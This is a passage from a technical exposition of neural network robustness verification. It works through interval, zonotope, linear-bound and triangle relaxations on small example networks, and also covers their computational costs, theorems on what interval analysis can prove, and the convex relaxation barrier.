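2. Replacing r by its upper line gives y ≤ x₂ + (v + 1)/2. With x₂ ≤ 1 and v ≤ 1, this is still 2.
3. Replacing v by x₁ − x₂ gives y ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1.5.

*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (Müller, Serre and colleagues, 2020) describes a fast version of DeepPoly that computes such a candidate bound at every layer and keeps the best one. For the lower bound, the same steps give y ≥ αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂ ≥ 0 for any α, so y lies in [0, 1.5].

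At the inputs, a formula gives the extreme values directly. If X contains all x with |xᵢ − x₀ᵢ| ≤ ε, the maximum of a·x + b is

a·x₀ + ε(|a₁| + |a₂| + …) + b.

In the example, x₀ = (0.5, 0.5), ε = 0.5, a = (0.5, 0.5) and b = 0.5, so the formula again gives 1.5. Zhang and colleagues also state the formula for other kinds of ball, with a different norm of a. Their method also covers smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid, using chords and tangents as the two lines.

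A second network shows why it matters which quantity the verifier bounds. Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues (2019), in *Optimization and Abstraction*, define two hidden units on the unit square,

r₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 3x₂ + 1) and r₂ = ReLU(3x₂ + 1),

and two scores,

A = r₁ + 1.1r₂ − 3 and B = −r₁ + r₂ + 1.2.

The specification is that B always exceeds A. The second ReLU is stable, and the input of the first ranges over [−2, 2]. Back-substitution on each score separately gives A ≤ 1.9 and B ≥ 0.2, which proves nothing. But the difference is B − A = 4.2 − 2r₁ − 0.1r₂. Here r₁ has a negative coefficient, so its upper line enters the lower bound, and the result is

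B − A ≥ 1.1 − x₁ + 2.7x₂ ≥ 0.1.

The specification holds, and the bound of 0.1 is the true minimum of the difference between the two scores. Verifiers get this bound by writing the difference into the weights of the last layer. Intervals can't prove the specification even with this step, since r₁ ≤ 2 and r₂ ≤ 4 only give a lower bound of −0.2.

Anderson and colleagues use this network to show how a zonotope analysis can fail. Their analysis uses a different ReLU rule, from the earlier tool AI², which cuts the zonotope where the ReLU's input is zero, applies the ReLU to each piece, and encloses both results in one new zonotope. That new zonotope contains a point where the two scores tie at 1.2. They remove this point by keeping the two pieces separate. The parallel-line rule gives the same bound of 0.1 as back-substitution without the split, because both use the same upper line for r₁. A zonotope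 analysis's ability to prove a property therefore depends on its ReLU rule as much as on the shape.

### The triangle relaxation

Linear bound propagation has to settle on one lower line per ReLU. The triangle relaxation keeps both extreme lines together with the chord:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r ≤ u(v − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities describe a triangle, the smallest convex set that contains the graph of the ReLU over [l, u]. The verifier now keeps the hidden neurons as variables instead of eliminating them. It combines their inequalities with the equations of the affine layers and uses a linear programming solver to find the largest and smallest output they allow. Baader and colleagues point out that rewriting everything in terms of the inputs, as back-substitution does, could make the number of constraints grow exponentially with depth.

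For the max network, the program is to maximise x₂ + r subject to

0 ≤ x₁, x₂ ≤ 1, r ≥ 0, r ≥ x₁ − x₂, r ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2.

The optimum is 1.5, at x₁ = x₂ = 1 and r = 0.5, while the minimum is 0. The extra work has gained nothing over zonotopes or linear bounds. The solution also shows where all three lose precision. At x₁ = x₂ = 1 the ReLU's input is 0, so its true output is 0, but the chord allows 0.5. The point (v, r) = (0, 0.5) lies halfway between (−1, 0) and (1, 1), which both belong to the graph, so every convex set around the graph has to contain it. (A later section takes up what follows from this for networks in general.)

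The relational domains would prove the specification y ≤ 1.6, but intervals would not. All of them would return "unknown" for y ≤ 1.2, although it is true.

### A network on which the relational domains differ

On the max network only the chord matters, and the relational domains all share it. They differ in their lower lines, which matter for

g(x) = 4·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x) − x, with x between −1 and 3.

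This network computes 4|x| − x. Its minimum is 0, at x = 0, and its maximum is 9, at x = 3. Both ReLUs are unstable because the input of the first ranges over [−1, 3] and that of the second over [−3, 1].

With intervals, the first ReLU lies in [0, 3], the second in [0, 1] and −x in [−3, 1], so g lies in [−3, 17].

The zonotope has slope 3/4 at the first ReLU and 1/4 at the second, with μ = 3/8 at both. Since x = 1 + 2e₁, the sum is

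x + 3 + 1.5e₂ + 1.5e₃ = 4 + 2e₁ + 1.5e₂ + 1.5e₃,

which has the range [−1, 9].

For linear bounds, CROWN's area rule sets α = 1 at the first ReLU, where u = 3 exceeds |l| = 1, and α = 0 at the second, where |l| = 3 exceeds u = 1. This gives a lower bound of 4x + 0 − x = 3x, which has a minimum of −3 at x = −1. The two chords give an upper bound of 3(x + 1) + (3 − x) − x = x + 6, which has a maximum of 9 at x = 3.

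The linear program keeps both lower lines of each ReLU. Together they give the lower bound 4·max(0, x) + 4·max(0, −x) − x, which equals g, so the program finds the true minimum. Its range is [0, 9].

| Domain | max network | g |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−3, 17] |
| Linear bounds, slopes by the area rule | [0, 1.5] | [−3, 9] |
| Zonotopes | [0, 1.5] | [−1, 9] |
| Triangle relaxation | [0, 1.5] | [0, 9] |
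| True range | [0, 1] | [0, 9] |

The area rule does badly here because it handles each ReLU separately, without accounting for the term −x or the other ReLU. No other choice of zeros and ones would help, because all four combinations give −3 or worse.

Neither zonotopes nor linear bounds are always more precise. Zonotopes give tighter bounds on g, but for a single ReLU with inputs in [−3, 1], linear bounds with α = 0 give the exact lower bound of 0, while the zonotope gives −0.75. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) calls DeepPoly, which uses linear bounds, more precise than zonotopes on neural networks, but that ranking does not hold in every case.

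On trained networks, flexible slopes seem to work better on average. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that encloses each ReLU between the same two parallel lines as the zonotope. For each of 100 test images, they chose a wrong class at random and found the largest ε each method could certify, then averaged the results. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average rose from 0.0082 with Fast-Lin to 0.0100 with CROWN, a gain of 21 per cent. On a seven-layer network for the CIFAR-10 colour images, it rose from 0.0013 to 0.0017, a gain of 26 per cent. CROWN took roughly twice the computing time.

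### Optimising the lower slopes

Since every α between 0 and 1 is sound, a verifier is free to search for the values that give the best final bound. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) do this in *Fast and Complete*, with a method now usually called α-CROWN. The lower bound on the output is a function of all the slopes, and the software that trains networks can compute its gradient. The verifier takes a gradient step, moves any slope that has left [0, 1] back to the nearest end, and repeats. It can stop at any time with a valid bound. (The formula in the paper shows a minimum over α for the lower bound. The tightest bound needs a maximum.)

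For g, with slopes α₁ and α₂, back-substitution gives

g(x) ≥ (4α₁ − 4α₂ − 1)·x.

The area rule gives starting values of α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, where the factor is 3 and the bound is −3. Gradient steps then lower α₁ and raise α₂. Once α₁ − α₂ = 1/4, the factor and the bound are both 0, which is the true minimum. The search thus finds the same bound as the linear program without using a solver.

Xu and colleagues cite a result by Salman and colleagues that the slopes correspond to the dual variables of the linear program. The best slopes therefore give the same answer as the triangle relaxation whenever both use the same bounds l and u at every hidden neuron, not only in this example. A gradient search may not find the best slopes, so its bounds are likely to be slightly worse in practice.

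Xu and colleagues found that α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program. The lower and upper bounds l and u on each ReLU's input come from back-substitution through the earlier layers, so they also depend on the slopes, and α-CROWN can tighten them as it searches for better slopes. A linear program has to treat l and u as constants to keep its constraints linear.

A third hidden unit on top of g shows the effect. Let

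h(x) = ReLU(g(x)) − g(x).

Because g is never negative, h is always 0. Suppose the verifier has bounded g by the area rule, which gives [−3, 9]. It then treats the last ReLU as unstable, and the chord allows an output as large as 3(g + 3)/4. The linear program's other constraints imply that g ≥ 0, but it still has to use this chord, so its upper bound on h is 2.25, reached at g = 0. α-CROWN first tightens the bounds on g to [0, 9]. The last ReLU is then stable and returns g unchanged, so h = 0 exactly.

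The optimised bounds have an advantage over a linear program with poor intermediate bounds, the kind most verifiers built at the time. In one illustration by Xu and colleagues, the linear program starts out much tighter than linear bounds with heuristic slopes, but the optimised bounds soon become tighter still. When they gave the solver the improved intermediate bounds, the linear program was again slightly tighter. Running the solver for every hidden neuron gives the tightest l and u that the triangles allow. This also repairs the example above, but it requires solving two linear programs per neuron.

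### What each domain costs

Interval analysis needs two matrix–vector products per layer, one for the centres and one for the radii, so it takes about twice as many operations as running the network once. For n layers of N neurons, this is on the order of n·N² operations.

A zonotope stores one coefficient per noise symbol for each neuron. An image with 3,072 pixel values starts with 3,072 symbols, and each unstable ReLU adds another. Every affine layer multiplies its weights by all of these coefficients, so if most ReLUs are unstable, analyzing a network with n layers of N neurons takes on the order of n²·N³ operations.

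Zhang and colleagues and Müller and colleagues both calculate that back-substitution takes the same order of computation. Each step multiplies two N-by-N matrices. A single pass from the output would take only n steps, but the ReLU rule requires l and u at every hidden neuron, so each layer needs its own pass back to the inputs.

Several shortcuts reduce the time and memory that back-substitution takes. In a convolutional layer, a neuron depends only on a small window of the previous layer, so Müller and colleagues restrict the matrices to those windows. *Scalable and Modular Robustness Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a block of layers once and then uses the summary instead of going back through each layer, which saves time and memory but loosens the bounds. A variant called BoxPoly computes intervals first and back-substitutes only for the ReLUs that the intervals don't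 prove stable.

Linear programming also takes polynomial time in theory, but in practice it is much slower than computing linear bounds by back-substitution. Zhang and colleagues found that solving the linear program exactly for every neuron was orders of magnitude slower than computing their bounds, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) reports that verifiers based on the triangle relaxation took significantly more time than optimised linear bounds. Xu and colleagues estimate that their optimisation is one or two orders of magnitude faster than solving a linear program. Part of the reason is that back-substitution consists of matrix products, which graphics processors compute very quickly, while solvers for linear programs make poor use of these processors.

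In *Fast and Scalable Abstract Interpretation for Deep Neural Networks*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) tested how large a network several domains can handle, using 44 networks, 80 gigabytes of graphics memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. Their new tool, Scepter, precomputes everything that depends only on the network's architecture. It completed both interval analysis and DeepPoly on VGG-16, an image network with 13.6 million neurons by their count. The largest network it completed with zonotopes had 558,000 neurons. None of the older DeepPoly programs they tested handled more than about 968,000. The developers made these measurements themselves, and a completed run means only that the tool produced bounds, which at such sizes may well be too loose to prove robustness at a useful ε.

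### Constraints that link several neurons

All the rules so far treat each ReLU separately, and they can therefore miss relations that hold between two ReLUs. The two units in g are an example. For every x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x.

A network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x always outputs 0, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. But for x between −1 and 3, the linear program returns [−0.75, 0.75]. Under the triangle relaxation, each ReLU can take any value from 0 to 0.75 at x = 0, independently of the other, so one can be 0.75 while the other is 0. Adding the equation ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x as a constraint would tighten the bounds to exactly 0.

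Multi-neuron relaxations use constraints that relate several neurons to one another. k-ReLU takes groups of k neurons in the same layer and computes the smallest convex set that contains their joint inputs and outputs, instead of using k separate triangles. A group can have up to 2ᵏ combinations of active and inactive neurons, so k has to be small. PRIMA approximates these sets, which makes it practical to handle many overlapping groups. The resulting inequalities are linear, so a verifier can add them to the linear program.

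Semidefinite relaxations start from an exact description of the ReLU that involves a product:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ v, r·(r − v) = 0.

The last equation forces r to be either 0 or v, and the two inequalities make it the larger of the two. The verifier introduces a new variable for every product of two neurons and arranges these variables in a matrix M. If the variables equalled the true products, M would have rank one and be positive semidefinite (meaning that no choice of numbers t makes the sum of tᵢtⱼMᵢⱼ negative). The rank condition makes the problem hard, so the relaxation drops it and keeps the semidefinite condition. Because M has an entry for each pair of neurons, this condition constrains all the neurons jointly. Baader and colleagues describe the relaxation as tighter but less efficient. The number of entries in M is the square of the number of neurons, and the first verifier of this type,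 according to Zhang and colleagues, handled only networks with one hidden layer.

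## What interval analysis can and cannot prove

Interval bounds depend on how a network computes its function, and two networks that compute the same function can have very different bounds. Consider the function that equals 1 for x ≤ 0, falls along 1 − x between 0 and 1, and stays at 0 from there on. Both of these networks compute it:

p(x) = ReLU(1 − x) − ReLU(−x)

q(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x))

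For x between −1 and 1, interval analysis gives bounds of [−1, 2] for p and [0, 1] for q. The true range is [0, 1]. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) makes the same point with another pair of networks for this function. For inputs in [0, 1], their bounds are [0, 1.5] and [0, 1].

People who train a network choose its weights, so they can look for a network like q. Two theorems about whether such networks exist seem to contradict each other. Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved that for every continuous function, some network has interval bounds arbitrarily close to the function's true range. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) proved in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that for any ReLU network that classifies a certain dataset of three points, there is a valid specification that interval analysis cannot prove.

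### Increasing and decreasing functions

The network q owes its exact bounds to a clipping step,

β − ReLU(β − z),

which returns z as long as z is at most β, and returns β otherwise. Each of the two subtractions swaps the ends of an interval, so together they restore the order, and [l, u] becomes [min(l, β), min(u, β)]. Nothing is lost.

Clipping is enough to build any increasing piecewise-linear function f of one variable so that its interval bounds are exact. Suppose f rises by β between the breakpoints s and t, with slope β/(t − s). The step

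β − ReLU(β − (β/(t − s))·ReLU(x − s))

is 0 up to s, rises to β at t, and stays there. The function f is its value at the left end of its domain plus one such step for each linear piece. For x in [l, u], every step has its lowest value at l and its highest at u, and interval analysis finds both. The bounds on the sum are therefore f(l) and f(u), which are the true minimum and maximum. For a decreasing function, one puts a minus sign in front.

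The more obvious way to write a piecewise linear function is to add or subtract a ReLU wherever the slope changes. This makes a ramp from 0 to 1 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), for which interval analysis returns [−1, 2] when x is between 0 and 2. Writing the same ramp as a step, 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)), gives [0, 1] for the same inputs.

The signs of the weights explain the difference. Along every path from the input to the output of a step, the weights multiply to a positive number, so increasing x never lowers the output. In the subtracted version, increasing x raises the output along one path and lowers it along the other, and interval analysis lets each path take its extreme value independently. Writing the absolute value as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) creates the same conflict. For x between −1 and 1, both terms lie in [0, 1], so interval analysis gives [0, 2], although |x| never exceeds 1.

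### Every continuous function, approximately

Let n be a network, and write n#(B) for its interval bounds on a box B. The network approximates a function f in the interval sense, with error δ, if for every box B in the domain

[l + δ, u − δ] ⊆ n#(B) ⊆ [l − δ, u + δ],

where l and u are the minimum and maximum of f on B. If B is a single point, this is ordinary approximation, |f(x) − n(x)| ≤ δ. The bounds do not have to contain [l, u], because n is only close to f; they always contain the range of n itself. The theorem of Baader and colleagues, known as interval universal approximation, is that such a ReLU network exists for every continuous f on a closed and bounded domain and for every δ > 0.

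Textbook proofs of ordinary approximation cut the domain into cells and add up one bump per cell. That does not work here. One can write the constant function 1 on [0, 1] as a sum of ten overlapping tents, but each tent ranges over [0, 1], so the interval bounds on the sum reach up to 10. Baader and colleagues cut up the range of the function as well. The absolute value shows how this helps. Divide the heights from 0 to 1 into K slices and, for k = 0, …, K − 1, let

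sliceₖ(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − K·ReLU(x − k/K) − K·ReLU(−x − k/K)).

Slice k is 0 when |x| is at most k/K and 1 when |x| is at least (k + 1)/K. For x between −1 and 1, the average of all K slices is exactly |x|.

When K = 10 and x is between −0.75 and 0.75, slices 0 to 6 range over [0, 1], so their interval bounds are exact. Slices 8 and 9 are exactly 0. The error comes from slice 7, whose true maximum is ½. Interval analysis adds ½ from the left side to ½ from the right and gets 1. The resulting upper bound is 0.8, while the true maximum is 0.75 and ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) gives a bound of 1.5. On any box, at most one slice is inexact in this way, and the bound is never off by more than 1/(2K).

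For a general function f, Baader and colleagues use slices of height δ/2 and cover the domain with a grid fine enough that f changes by at most δ/2 between neighbouring grid points. Each slice needs a network that outputs 1 where f lies above the slice and 0 where f lies below it. To build this network, they take every rectangle of grid cells on which f is above the slice and construct a bump that equals 1 on the rectangle and falls to 0 before the next grid line. They then add up the bumps and clip the sum at 1.

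The construction uses all rectangles, not only single cells, to handle boxes that span several cells. If f lies well above the slice on such a box, one of the rectangles contains the whole box, and the bounds on its bump are [1, 1]. The other bumps can only add to that, and clipping brings the sum back to exactly 1. If f lies well below the slice on the box, every bump is exactly 0. The bounds on a slice never leave [0, 1], so they are also exact for a slice whose values run from 0 to 1. Only the bounds on the slices next to the minimum and maximum of f on the box can be inexact. There are two such slices at each end, and their total error is at most δ at each end.

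*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most activation functions in use. The paper calls an activation squashable if it can be used to build a non-decreasing function with a finite limit at each end. The sigmoid is already such a function, and the ReLU can be used to build ReLU(1 − ReLU(−x)), which is 0 below −1 and 1 above 0. Multiplying the input by a large number brings any such function close to a jump, and the bumps can be built from jumps.

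### The size of the network

For m inputs, a bump takes 10m − 3 ReLUs in the original proof and 4m + 2 in Wang and colleagues' proof. For an image of 784 pixels, the smaller number is 3,138, which is manageable. The obstacle is the number of bumps. Even with only two grid cells per pixel, each pixel has three possible ranges of cells (the lower, the upper, or both), so there are up to 3⁷⁸⁴ rectangles, or about 10³⁷⁴.

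Wang and colleagues also show that nobody is likely to find a fast construction. For networks whose m inputs and single output all lie between 0 and 1, estimating the output's minimum and maximum to within δ is NP-hard for every δ below ½. At δ = ½ the problem is trivial, because ½ is always a close enough estimate of both.

The proof translates a 3-SAT formula into a network, as in the earlier proof that verification is hard, but adds a gap between the maximum outputs for satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas. The output rises above ½ + δ for some input if the formula has a satisfying assignment and stays below ½ − δ for every input if it has none, so a rough estimate of the maximum is enough to tell which is the case. Steep steps create this gap by making a literal fully true only at 0.7 or above and false at 0.6 or below. Setting every input to ½, which defeats a naive encoding, therefore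 makes every literal false.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can turn every given network into one that approximates it in the interval sense. If one existed, a single interval pass over the whole cube on the new network would estimate the original network's range, and 3-SAT could then be solved in polynomial time. Like the earlier hardness results, this one concerns the worst case.

### The absolute value, exactly

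The sliced network computes |x| without error, and more slices tighten its interval bounds, but for no K are the bounds exact on every box. No other ReLU network can achieve this either, which follows from the central theorem of Mirman and colleagues. Suppose that a ReLU network f has the same output y at every point of a closed and bounded set S. Then there is a box M strictly inside the smallest box around S such that y lies in f#(M). ("Strictly inside" ignores any side of the smallest box that has zero length.)

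For the absolute value, let S contain the two points −1 and 1, where the output is 1. By the theorem, there is an interval M = [a, b] with −1 < a ≤ b < 1 whose output bounds include 1. But |x| is less than 1 everywhere on M, so these bounds are not exact.

The error in ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) comes from pairs of ReLU outputs that no input produces but interval analysis cannot exclude. The inputs −1 and 1 give the pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both sum to 1. Their midpoint, (½, ½), also sums to 1 and is one such impossible pair. For x between −½ and ½, interval analysis bounds each ReLU by [0, ½], which allows this pair. The resulting output bounds are [0, 1], even though |x| is at most ½.

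Any other network for |x| must also give the same output for −1 and 1, so some operation has to merge them into one value. Copying a value or multiplying it by a non-zero constant never merges different values. A ReLU merges two different numbers only if neither is positive, and then the number halfway between them also becomes 0. Addition behaves as in the example. Whenever two points merge, a point in the middle therefore gives the same result. A second lemma extends this back to the input: any box strictly inside the smallest box around a layer's outputs is also within the interval bounds of some strictly smaller box of inputs. The full proof is by induction over the network's operations.

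The journal version, *The Fundamental Limits of Neural Networks for Interval Certified Robustness* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2022), claims in its abstract that this limit holds for non-invertible functions in general, which is more than the theorem supports. The function min(x, 1) is not invertible, because it equals 1 for every x above 1, but 1 − ReLU(1 − x) computes it with exact bounds on every box. An error follows only if f takes some value y at two points and nowhere between them. A continuous function of one variable that rises and later falls, or falls and later rises, always does this for some y. Together with the step construction, this shows that a continuous piecewise-linear function on a bounded interval has a network with exact interval bounds on every box if and only if it never changes direction. Some convex functions, such as |x|, do change direction, and the later paper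 on convex relaxations by Baader and colleagues describes the limit as affecting some convex functions of one variable.

### Three points on a line

The three-point result applies this theorem to classification. The points are −2, 0 and 2, and the network's output must be positive at 0 and negative at −2 and 2. Neighbouring points are 2 apart, so their neighbourhoods can have a radius of up to 1 without overlapping. Mirman and colleagues call a network completely provable on these points if, for every ε below 1, interval analysis proves that the output has the right sign everywhere within distance ε of each point.

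The function 1 − |x| is a completely robust classifier because it is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside that range, which makes all the specifications true. But no ReLU network is completely provable. Its output would have to be negative just below −1 and positive just above, so by continuity it would be 0 at −1, and likewise at 1. By the theorem, some interval strictly between −1 and 1 then has bounds that include 0. For ε close enough to 1, the neighbourhood of the middle point contains that interval, so interval analysis cannot prove that the output is positive throughout the neighbourhood.

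How much interval analysis leaves unproven depends on the network. The table compares different ways of building 1 − |x| by the radii around the middle point for which interval analysis proves that the output is positive. The sliced versions use two extra ReLUs to continue the function beyond −1 and 1.

| Network for the absolute value | ReLUs | Radii proven around 0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | 2 | below 0.5 |
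| 10 slices | 32 | below 0.95 |
| 100 slices | 302 | below 0.995 |

In this example, the only specifications that interval analysis cannot prove are those whose neighbourhoods almost touch the decision boundary, and there are fewer of them with a larger network.

The limit is more severe for networks with only one hidden layer. Mirman and colleagues consider points at 2, 4, 6 and so on, with alternating labels. They require the network to output exactly +1 or −1 at each point, and interval analysis to prove that the output has the right sign everywhere within distance α of the point. For any α between 0 and 1, no network with one hidden layer can meet both requirements for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points. With α = 0.1, this rules out 25 or more points, even though the neighbourhoods are only 0.2 wide and 1.8 apart.

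This is because a ReLU in a single hidden layer, once active, stays active to one end of the line. Each time the function changes direction, it needs new ReLUs to cancel the slope of the old ones. The slopes partly cancel in the function, but interval analysis adds their absolute values, so towards one end of the line the width of the bounds grows with the number of points and eventually exceeds the output of ±1.

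A second hidden layer removes the problem as long as α is below 1. Around a positive point c, build the bump

ReLU(1 − s·ReLU(x − c − α) − s·ReLU(c − α − x)), with s = 1/(2 − 2α).

The bump for a positive point c has interval bounds of exactly [1, 1] on the neighbourhood of c and [0, 0] on the neighbourhood of every other point. Adding one bump for each positive point, doubling the sum and subtracting 1 gives a network that classifies any number of points with alternating labels. The network's interval bounds on these neighbourhoods are exact, and it uses three ReLUs per positive point.

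### Which premises differ

The approximation theorem allows an error of δ. If f has a margin c > 0 on a box, meaning that f is at least c there, then interval analysis gives a positive lower bound on that box for a network that approximates f with δ < c. For a finite list of closed boxes on which f is positive, a single network with δ below the smallest margin has a positive lower bound on every box. The three-point problem involves infinitely many boxes. At radius ε, the function 1 − |x| has a margin of 1 − ε, which shrinks to 0 as ε approaches 1, so no positive δ is small enough for every ε.

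Robustness benchmarks fix one ε and a finite set of images. The bump above extends to these benchmarks if any two images of different classes differ by more than 2ε in at least one pixel. Each image gets its own bump, in which the two inner ReLUs are summed over all pixels, with the image's pixel values in place of c, ε in place of α and a large enough s. The score of a class is the sum of the bumps for its images. Interval analysis then proves every image in the set robust. The network needs 2m + 1 ReLUs per image of m pixels, or about 94 million for 60,000 images of 784 pixels.

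Mirman and colleagues give a weak argument that their theorems explain why the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was then roughly 60 per cent, while networks without certificates exceeded 95 per cent ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem concerns neighbourhoods that grow until they touch, and the stronger limit applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. Neither theorem rules out 100 per cent certified accuracy when ε is fixed, the images are separated and the network has at least two hidden layers.

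Any network can be given exact interval bounds on a single box. If the true output range on that box is [l, u], clipping the output below at l and above at u ensures that the interval bounds are no wider than [l, u]. This is useless for verification because the range must be known before clipping, but it shows that the impossibility theorem depends on requiring exact bounds on every box at once.

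These results don't show how to find a good network by training. The network with one bump per image has perfect certified accuracy on the images it stores, but it gives every class a score of 0 on most others. The theorem of Baader and colleagues guarantees that for any trained network there is a second one that behaves almost identically on all inputs, including new ones, and that interval analysis can certify nearly as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. They conclude that if training does not find this second network, either the architecture was too small or the optimiser failed. That is correct, but the architecture may need 10³⁷⁴ bumps to be large enough. A later section covers how well training with intervals works in practice.

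Both theorems also depend on the kind of unit. Mirman and colleagues note that their argument extends to bounded activations that never decrease, but not to others. If the activation is the absolute value, a single unit computes |x| and its bounds are exact. In Mirman and colleagues' preliminary experiments, however, such activations made networks no easier to train or certify. appliedAI's *Boosting certified robustness of l infinity distance nets* contrasts the impossibility result with networks built from ℓ∞-distance units, which measure the largest coordinate difference between an input and a stored vector. For suitably separated data, such a network reaches 100 per cent robust accuracy with one unit per training example. ReLU networks can also be certified on separated data, though with more units, which weakens the contrast.

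### Networks of floating-point numbers

All of these theorems are about real numbers, but a computer runs a network on a finite set of floating-point numbers and rounds the result of every operation. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove a stronger version of interval universal approximation for this setting in *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*. For any function on the cube of inputs between −1 and 1, continuous or not, there is a floating-point network whose interval bounds on every box equal the true minimum and maximum of the function's rounded values, with no δ.

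This would contradict the impossibility theorem if the inputs were real numbers. The theorem's proof relies on finding a point halfway between any two others and a slightly smaller box inside any given box, which is impossible when the points are neighbouring floating-point numbers. The sliced network for |x| illustrates the difference. Its only errors come from partly filled slices. If both ends of the box are multiples of 1/K, every slice is either full or empty, so the bounds are exact. With real numbers, some boxes have ends between the multiples however many slices there are, but with a finite set of numbers, one can add slices until no such box is left. That would take a huge number of slices, since there are about a billion 32-bit floating-point numbers between 0 and 1, and this sketch ignores the rounding errors that Hwang and colleagues have to control.

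The theorem covers nearly all activation functions used in practice, and even networks with no activation function. With real numbers, a network without activations can only compute a linear function plus a constant, but rounding lets it compute other functions. For example, in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, numbers just above 2²³ are 1 apart, so adding 2²³ to a number x between 0 and 1 and then subtracting it gives a step function that is 0 if x is at most ½ and 1 if x is larger.

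It follows that for any robust floating-point classifier, there is a network that makes exactly the same predictions and that interval analysis proves robust. This includes the classifier for the three points, once they are scaled to fit between −1 and 1. The ideal classifier can jump from negative to positive without passing through 0, and the network can reproduce the jump. Hwang and colleagues conclude that requiring provable robustness does not fundamentally limit what floating-point networks can express. Like the theorem for real numbers, their theorem shows only that such a network exists. It also holds only for a fixed order of additions, because changing the order can change a floating-point sum.

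## The limits of convex relaxations

Interval analysis discards all relations between neurons, and a verifier that keeps such relations avoids some of its limits. Others remain because zonotopes, linear bounds, triangles and multi-neuron relaxations all enclose the possible values in a convex set, which contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The values that a ReLU network takes at a hidden layer often don't form a convex set, and the enclosure then includes values that no input produces.

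### The single-neuron barrier

By 2019 there were many verifiers of this kind. Some propagated linear bounds or zonotopes. Others worked on a dual problem, looking for multipliers that prove a lower bound on the output instead of looking for the lowest output itself. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that all these methods replace each activation function with a convex set around its graph and treat the rest of the network exactly. For a ReLU, the smallest such set is the triangle. No method in this family can therefore give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses a triangle for every unstable ReLU, with the bounds l and u on each ReLU's input computed by linear programs of the same kind.

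Using the dual problem does not avoid this limit. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the relaxed problem has the same optimal value as the relaxed problem. They also prove that, for ReLUs and most other common activations, the dual of the original, non-convex problem gives the same bound as the best relaxation.

How much this limit matters depends on how far the best linear program is from the exact answer. Measuring that gap takes a lot of computation, because every hidden neuron needs two linear programs. Salman and colleagues used more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 nodes to do it. They measured robust error, the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as given or after some change within ε. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound because every image it fails to certify counts as an error.

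The table shows the results, as percentages, for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver was limited to one hour per image, and where it ran out of time, the table gives a range.

| Training | ε | Attack | Exact solver | Best triangle program | Fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4 | 20.4–48.7 | 65.7 | 75.9 |
| On attacked images | 0.03 | 4.2 | 4.2–5.8 | 10.0 | 13.4 |
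| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9 | 16.3–34.4 | 61.6 | 71.3 |
| On certified bounds | 0.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 | 17.2 | 18.3 |

In the third row, the exact solver proved that the robust error is at most 34.4 per cent, while the best triangle program could not prove a bound below 61.6 per cent. So at least 27 per cent of the test images are robust, but no verifier in the family can prove it. Replacing the fast bounds with the best possible ones closed only about 10 points of the gap.

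In the last row, by contrast, the network was trained to minimise the fast bounds themselves, and the best triangle program is within 3 points of the true value. Salman and colleagues therefore say that the barrier need not be a problem for people who train networks to be certified. It is still a problem for anyone who has to verify a network that someone else trained without verification in mind.

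A second experiment compared the largest radius each method could certify with the smallest change an attack needed. On MNIST, the attack's change was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the certified radius for networks trained ordinarily or on attacked images, and less than 1.5 times as large for networks trained on certified bounds. On CIFAR-10, it was 1.5 to 2 times as large. These figures come from ten images per dataset, and the attack doesn't always find the smallest change, which may explain part of the gap.

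### Which functions each relaxation can analyse precisely

Measurements on particular networks do not show whether other networks that compute the same functions could be analyzed more precisely. In their paper on expressivity, Baader and colleagues study which functions have at least one ReLU network that can be analyzed precisely, meaning that the computed bounds equal the true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs. The table gives their results for continuous piecewise-linear functions, along with earlier results for intervals. "Yes" means that every function in the class has such a network.

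| Inputs | Relaxation | Monotone | Convex | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Intervals | yes | no | no |
| One | Linear bounds, lower slope always 0 | yes | yes | open |
| One | Linear bounds, lower slope always 1 | yes | yes | open |
| One | Triangle | yes | yes | open |
| One | Multi-neuron, all ReLUs of a layer | yes | yes | yes |
| Two or more | Triangle | no | no | no |

The network g from an earlier section, 4·ReLU(x) + 4·ReLU(−x) − x, shows how the convex case works. For x between −1 and 3, no choice of zeros and ones as lower slopes gave a lower bound better than −3. But the same function can also be written as

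3·ReLU(x) + 5·ReLU(−x).

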